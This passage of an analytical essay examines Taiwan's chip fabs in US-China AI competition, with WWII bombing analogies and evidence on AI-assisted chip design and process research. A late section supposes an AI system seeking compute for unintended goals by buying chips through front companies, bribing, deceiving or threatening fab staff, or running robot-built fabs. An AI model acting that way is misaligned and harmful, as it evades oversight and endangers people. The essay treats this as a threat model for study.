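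A Chinese government that cared about relative compute and expected to keep falling behind could therefore see a benefit in destroying the fabs, even though it would have fewer chips itself. But it would do itself enormous harm just to stop the American lead from growing, and the United States would still have most of the world's compute. The benefit would also be smaller if China expected its own industry to catch up anyway.

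The attack would gain China little in a short contest. Two years later, the United States would still have about seven times as much compute as China, or more than five times without packaging.

### A settlement that trades chips or tools

China might be able to gain without destroying or capturing Taiwan's fabs. It could blockade Taiwan or take some of its outlying islands, then offer to stop in exchange for concessions. *Taiwan war timelines* suggests that Washington might agree to loosen export controls or even give China access to TSMC's or ASML's technology. A government that did not expect AI to become very powerful might think it was giving up little to end a crisis and open a market for American companies.

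Much would depend on what each side gave up in the settlement. If it let China buy a tenth of the world's new accelerators, China would get about 3 million H100e a year at this year's rate, over three times Huawei's total output. But the United States could stop the sales if China broke the agreement, and the chips already delivered would lose their importance within a few years.

EUV machines would have almost no effect at first, since Chinese fabs would need years to install them and develop a process. After that, the machines could let China make chips at 5 nm or below long before AI Futures Project expects it to have its own commercial EUV. ASML could refuse to service them if the agreement broke down, but that would help only while China still needed ASML's engineers and parts.

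As with export controls, chipmaking tools matter more in a long contest and chips matter more in a short one. A government that doesn't know how long the contest will last would therefore find it risky to concede either.

Stratechery argues that even without a crisis, the United States should sell Nvidia accelerators to China and let Huawei buy from TSMC, but ban sales of chip-making equipment to Chinese fabs. Its reasoning is that if only the United States had AI powerful enough to give it an unassailable military advantage, China's best strategy would be to destroy TSMC, so it is safer if China depends on TSMC too.

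Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared selling China advanced AI chips to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". His objection is strongest if the next few years decide the contest, because chips delivered now would help China during those years. Stratechery's proposal also assumes that dependence would restrain Beijing, which the history of the silicon shield only weakly supports. Still, unlike a concession made under blockade, a peacetime sale doesn't reward China for using force.

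### Ball bearings and synthetic fuel

In the Second World War, the Allies tried to defeat Germany by bombing industrial bottlenecks. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, a government study, later examined how well this had worked, and two of its cases had very different results.

Nearly every German vehicle, aircraft and gun needed ball bearings, and plants around the town of Schweinfurt made about half of those bearings. American bombers attacked in August 1943, and by September output there had fallen to 35% of its earlier level. A second raid in October did more damage, but the Americans lost about 60 bombers and stayed away for four months.

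In that time, Germany put one official in charge with first claim on workers and materials, moved production to other sites, redesigned equipment to need fewer bearings, and drew on its stocks. The bombs had also damaged the buildings more than the machines inside. By the autumn of 1944 output was back to its earlier level, and the survey found no evidence that the raids had measurably affected essential war production.

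The attacks on synthetic fuel worked much better. Germany had little oil and made fuel from coal in a small number of large plants. These plants were producing about 316,000 tons a month when the campaign began in May 1944. Output fell to 107,000 tons in June and 17,000 in September. Hundreds of thousands of workers repaired the plants, but the bombers kept coming back. They attacked Leuna, which the survey describes as the largest plant, 22 times, and it averaged 9% of its capacity from the first raid to the end of the war. Aircraft stood idle and new pilots went into combat with little training because fuel was so scarce.

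Fabs resemble the fuel plants more than the bearing factories. They are large, few and hard to move. Dust and vibration could ruin their delicate machines even if the building stayed standing, whereas the machine tools in Schweinfurt often survived the collapse of the roof. Chip buyers hold only weeks of stock, and redesigning a chip for another fab takes a year or longer. China could also strike Taiwan repeatedly from a short distance, without the losses that stopped the raids on Schweinfurt.

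But an accelerator keeps working for years, while fuel is gone once an army burns it. The German air force felt its fuel shortage within months. An American AI company that lost its supply of new chips would keep running its old ones, stop serving its least valuable customers and improve its software. The damage from losing fabs would therefore build up slowly, giving the victim time to do what Germany did with its bearings.

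The survey's findings also suggest that a single attack may not be enough. Both industries quickly lost most of their output, but the losses lasted only where the attackers returned before the defenders recovered. TSMC could not rebuild in Taiwan during a war, but it could keep building in Arizona and Japan, and stopping that would require attacking the United States and its allies.

### Would it settle the contest?

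Destroying Taiwan's fabs would probably delay the contest more than settle it. Both sides would have far fewer chips than planned and would race to build new capacity, while the United States would keep most of the installed compute. *Vision of Humanity* expects the United States, Europe, South Korea and Japan to emerge stronger in the long run, and China to struggle because of sanctions and its lag in advanced manufacturing. It gives no dates, but the estimates above also favor America and its allies. If replacing a useful share of Taiwan's output takes three to five years, they would have new leading-edge fabs in the early 2030s, well before China is likely to have its own EUV machines.

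They could still waste that advantage. Chinese output could catch up if packaging stayed in Taiwan, or if governments spread the machines over so many new sites that no site's staff learned to run them well. If an advance in AI during those years gave one side a lasting lead, the delay would have determined which chips were available at the time. In most such scenarios, the United States benefits because it starts with more chips.

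Control of working fabs would matter much more than their destruction. Nearly all of this year's new compute, about 30 million H100e (60 units), comes from chips made in Taiwan. If China took over the fabs and foreign companies kept supplying them with parts, chemicals and HBM, it would have about 69 units after one year and 122 after two. The United States, with Arizona's output, would have 73 and then 78, so China would overtake it in the second year.

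Without those suppliers, China would be little better off than if the fabs had been destroyed, though it would have some useful salvage. Its best chance of gaining an advantage from Taiwan's fabs is therefore a settlement that keeps the suppliers working. Its opponents' decisions about supplying the fabs would matter more than who had troops in Hsinchu.

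## Would more capable AI weaken these bottlenecks?

The estimates so far assume that people will keep designing chips, improving machines and building fabs at roughly the speed they do now. AI already does some of this work. It could get more compute out of each wafer through better designs, speed up research on new tools and processes, or make fabs quicker to build and easier to run. The evidence is strongest for chip design, but better designs don't increase the number of wafers.

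### Designing chips

The best-documented case at the leading edge is OpenAI's first accelerator, Jalapeño. According to OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), AI helped the team get from initial design to tape-out, when a finished design goes to the foundry, in nine months. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) puts the usual time at 18 to 36 months with teams of hundreds. That comparison probably overstates AI's effect. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) counts about 16 months from the first hiring, and also credits OpenAI's spending and a very strong team. Nobody knows how long the same team would have taken without AI.

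OpenAI says that AI made the chip's matrix circuits 10% smaller and another group of arithmetic circuits 8% smaller. If those circuits filled half of an 8 cm² die and the designers used the savings to shrink it, more dies would fit on a wafer and a smaller share of them would have a defect. At 0.1 defects per square centimeter, each wafer would give about 9% more working dies. That gain would be useful, but AI chip production has been growing by that much roughly every five weeks.

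After tape-out, Jalapeño still had to compete with other companies' chips for TSMC's 3 nm wafers and the newest HBM. OpenAI finished the design in November 2025, and Shan and colleagues expect most of the planned output at the end of 2027, two years later. The chip isn't designed for training, so OpenAI remains highly dependent on Nvidia, as Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) points out.

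AI agents can produce smaller designs with little help. Krishna and colleagues gave their agent a research paper and a page or so of instructions, and in 80 hours it designed an accelerator for running language models. *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA’s Jetson Orin Nano* (Buntz, 2026) reports that a startup's system designed another accelerator in less than two weeks from a specification written by two people. Both designs exist only on FPGAs, chips that engineers can rewire to try out a circuit. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes one person who directed a group of AI agents and went from nothing to tape-out in five weeks, on a manufacturing run shared with other designers.

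Google has used layouts from its AlphaChip system in three generations of TPU, according to the Tom's Hardware article *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas*. But AI does best at well-defined parts of chip design that software can score automatically, and people still guide much of the rest.

For a country worried about Taiwan, the most valuable use of AI in chip design might be moving designs to another foundry, which TSMC's Wei says takes about five years. Krishna and colleagues built an agent that restructured an encryption circuit to suit two targets, an FPGA and a model of a 7 nm process. An encryption circuit is tiny compared with a Blackwell, and a set of photomasks for a 2 nm chip costs more than $30 million, so a company would want to check an AI's work very carefully before manufacturing the chip. But if agents could cut the move to a year, Samsung's and Intel's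 fabs would be much better backups. Until then, cheaper design mostly leads more companies to compete for the same wafers.

### Research on tools and processes

Light blurs and distorts a pattern on its way to the wafer, so engineers alter the shapes on the photomask to compensate. They use long lists of rules, and a rule that fixes one spot can spoil another. In *VPEvolve*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent write and test such rules on 20 small pieces of a chip layout. With ten trials per piece, the agent cut the worst printing error from 20.2 nm to 10.5 nm on average, while the best of seven other automated methods reached 17.1 nm. The gain was much larger for transistor gates (18.3 to 5.4 nm) than for the first layer of wiring (22.1 to 15.7 nm).

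All of this was done in simulation, on a 45 nm-class design far coarser than an accelerator's. Samsung has also sped up this kind of calculation 20-fold using Nvidia's GPU software. That saves time before production starts but doesn't increase the fab's wafer output 20-fold.

Another experiment tested whether AI agents could tune a process that deposits films on a wafer one atomic layer at a time. In *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models*, Yanguas-Gil (2026) had agents running on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 find how long to expose the wafer to each of two gases. The agents reported success in all but one run, but in the hardest case GPT-5 chose settings that gave only 86% of full film growth on average. The reactor was also simulated, and both models are well behind today's best.

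Process research still requires a lot of physical work. The toolmaker Lam Research runs more than a million experiments a year, according to Electronics360. Lam says it has made process development up to 2.5 times faster, but it credits a network of laboratories working around the clock, not AI.

AI Futures Project expects that coding agents are already useful to lithography companies, because an EUV machine runs on millions of lines of code. Later, better simulations could replace some experiments, and automated laboratories could run the rest faster. The project does not estimate the effect and calls it a large source of uncertainty in its forecasts.

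### Building and running fabs

Samsung and Nvidia are building a "digital twin" of Samsung's fabs, a live simulation that staff can use to plan operations, spot faults and route materials. Nvidia describes it as a step toward a fully autonomous fab. These are still aims, and there is little public evidence that AI has raised a leading fab's output or shortened its construction.

Faster construction would also solve only part of the problem, because installing the machines and getting the process to work takes more than a year after the building is done. TSMC said in April 2026 that it had finished building its second Arizona fab, but that volume production would not begin until the second half of 2027.

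### Three feedback loops

If AI improves the things that AI is made from, each improvement can help produce the next. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a report from the research group Forethought, distinguish three such loops:

| Loop | What AI does | Time for one turn | Use of fabs | Chance that it speeds up on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves training methods and other software | About three months to train a new model, less for smaller upgrades | None; it uses installed chips | About 50% |
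| Chip technology | Improves chip designs, tools and processes | Many months | Existing fabs print the new chips | About 65% |
| Chip production | Builds and runs more fabs, with robots | Years | New fabs | About 80% |

A loop speeds up if doubling the effort put into it more than doubles its output, because each doubling then arrives sooner than the last. In software, the estimate is 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of research effort, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, so the loop could easily speed up or slow down. In chip technology, doubling all research inputs has historically produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar, though AI would supply only the thinking, not the laboratories. In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so even slight improvements to the robots would speed up the loop. Davidson and colleagues call these numbers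 very rough. They also assume that AI has fully taken over the work, and they leave out regulation and war.

They estimate that fabs can start printing a new chip design within weeks, and would then need about a year to make as many of the new chips as already exist. Jalapeño suggests a longer wait, at least for a first design. New manufacturing processes are also slow. TSMC introduced N3X, a variant of a process already in production, in 2023, qualified it in 2024 and began volume production in 2025. AI might shorten these delays, but today a software team could complete several rounds of improvement before a new process reached customers.

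The software loop will probably start first, making fabs less important initially. If software alone produced a very rapid advance, the contest could end before new factories mattered. Whoever already had the most chips and the best algorithms would most likely win, which points to the United States.

But the software loop could also slow down. In one of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, this happens after it has made AI about a thousand times more efficient, and further progress then depends on more and better chips. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would then have a lot of influence. Once robots could build fabs, countries with strong industry and permissive rules, such as China and the Gulf states, might do well. More capable AI could therefore make chip production less important for a year or two and far more important after that.

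### What AI can't hurry

Suppose a new process takes three years to develop, with one year spent on analysis and two on running wafers and waiting for results. If AI did the analysis ten times as fast, the total would fall from 36 months to about 25. Instant analysis would save only about one more month. But if the AI that was ten times as fast also chose experiments well enough to halve the number of rounds, the total would fall to about 13 months. Most of the possible gain therefore comes from needing fewer experiments, and the simulated studies above are only weak evidence that AI can achieve this with real wafers.

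Suppliers are another limit. A delay in one essential part can hold up a whole EUV machine, even if AI has sped up work on the others. Suppliers also need time to build and test new production lines.

### Does AI help the leader or the follower more?

The leader has more compute, but many engineering tasks need very little. Li and colleagues, most of them at ShanghaiTech University in China, used a free model with 27 billion parameters on four H100s. A shortage of accelerators therefore wouldn't stop China's toolmakers from using AI this way.

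A follower also has a better idea of where to look. In Yanguas-Gil's simulations, GPT-5 needed 10 to 18 experiments on average when it began far from the right settings, and 5 to 9 when it began close to them. Starting close also led to better films. Chinese lithography engineers have a similar head start, because ASML has already shown what works. AI Futures Project cites a Reuters report that about 100 recent graduates in China's EUV program reverse-engineer components, a job that AI could presumably speed up.

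The same proportional cut in defects helps a fab more when its yield is low. Halving defects from 0.1 to 0.05 per square centimeter would give a good fab 1.5 times as many working 8 cm² dies. Halving them from the 0.26 assumed earlier for SMIC would give it 2.8 times as many. But Huawei couldn't use the extra dies until it had more HBM.

The leader's main advantage is its data and how quickly it gets more. Davidson and colleagues point out that much chip-making knowledge passes from master to apprentice and never reaches the AI labs, so their models can't easily learn it. TSMC and ASML have decades of records that they could use to train AI. TSMC's shorter production cycle would also let it test an AI's suggestions much faster than SMIC could.

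AI will probably do more to help China reach technologies that others already have than to help it match TSMC's output. If AI cut the remaining work by 30%, as in the first case above, AI Futures Project's earliest date for commercial Chinese EUV would move from 2037 to about 2034. TSMC and ASML would be using AI during those years too. China would still need suppliers for everything else, and its companies have barely started research on EUV photoresist.

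### AI systems that want more compute

So far AI has been a tool for people competing for compute, but an AI system might also seek compute for itself, for example to run more copies of itself in pursuit of a goal its developers never intended. It could steal or rent existing chips, but the total supply could grow only if fabs kept running.

Davidson and colleagues argue that even after AI has taken over chip research, the owners of the chip supply chain might keep significant indirect power, because progress would still depend on their factories. They are writing about countries and companies, but an AI system acting on its own would depend on the factories too, which might restrain it. If it killed or drove away the people who run them, it would have only the chips already installed. At a retirement rate of 10% a year, half of those would be gone in less than seven years, and probably sooner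 with nobody to repair them.

That is a good reason for such a system not to destroy its suppliers, but it could still gain power over them. It could buy chips through ordinary companies. TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025 and would struggle to tell whether a customer was acting for an AI. Fab workers can't refuse to help an AI if they don't know they are helping one. A system that could reach its goal with existing chips would hardly depend on the fabs.

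In Davidson and colleagues' third loop, robots mine and transport the materials, then build and run the fabs. A system that controlled those robots could expand without anyone's cooperation, which would remove the remaining restraint. The researchers expect this loop to come last because it involves many different physical tasks and robotics has progressed slowly. Modern fabs already move wafers automatically, but people still install and repair the machines.

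The restraint would weaken well before fabs stopped needing people entirely. TSMC has tens of thousands of employees today. If a fab network needed only a few hundred specialists, an AI could bribe, deceive or threaten them much more easily.

### Attacking before the lead is decisive

A government that expects a rival's AI to give it a decisive lead has a reason to attack first. *Taiwan war timelines*, an openly speculative essay, warns that if leaders began to see AI this way, attacks on fabs and data centers would be likely, with little room left for safety research or cooperation. Hendrycks and colleagues think the same danger could create stability through what they call "mutual assured AI malfunction". They expect states to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centers if necessary, and they expect this threat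 to deter every state from making such a bid.

The best target would depend on which feedback loop the attacker feared. The software loop runs on chips already installed, so stopping it would mean attacking data centers. Fabs would be the better target for an attacker more worried about the other two loops.

A government that expects a rival to build automated fabs might also want to attack before they are running, because the faster fab capacity grows, the less time an attack gains. If a country's capacity doubles every year, destroying half of it sets the country back about a year, provided it can keep growing at the same rate. If robots had cut the doubling time to three months, the same attack would set it back only about three months.

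A government might also be wrong about how close its rival was. Satellites can show a fab being built for years before it makes a chip, but a software breakthrough would happen inside data centers that look the same from above. Deterrence of the kind Hendrycks and colleagues describe depends on each side knowing what the other is doing, and a government that couldn't tell might attack over a lead that didn't exist.
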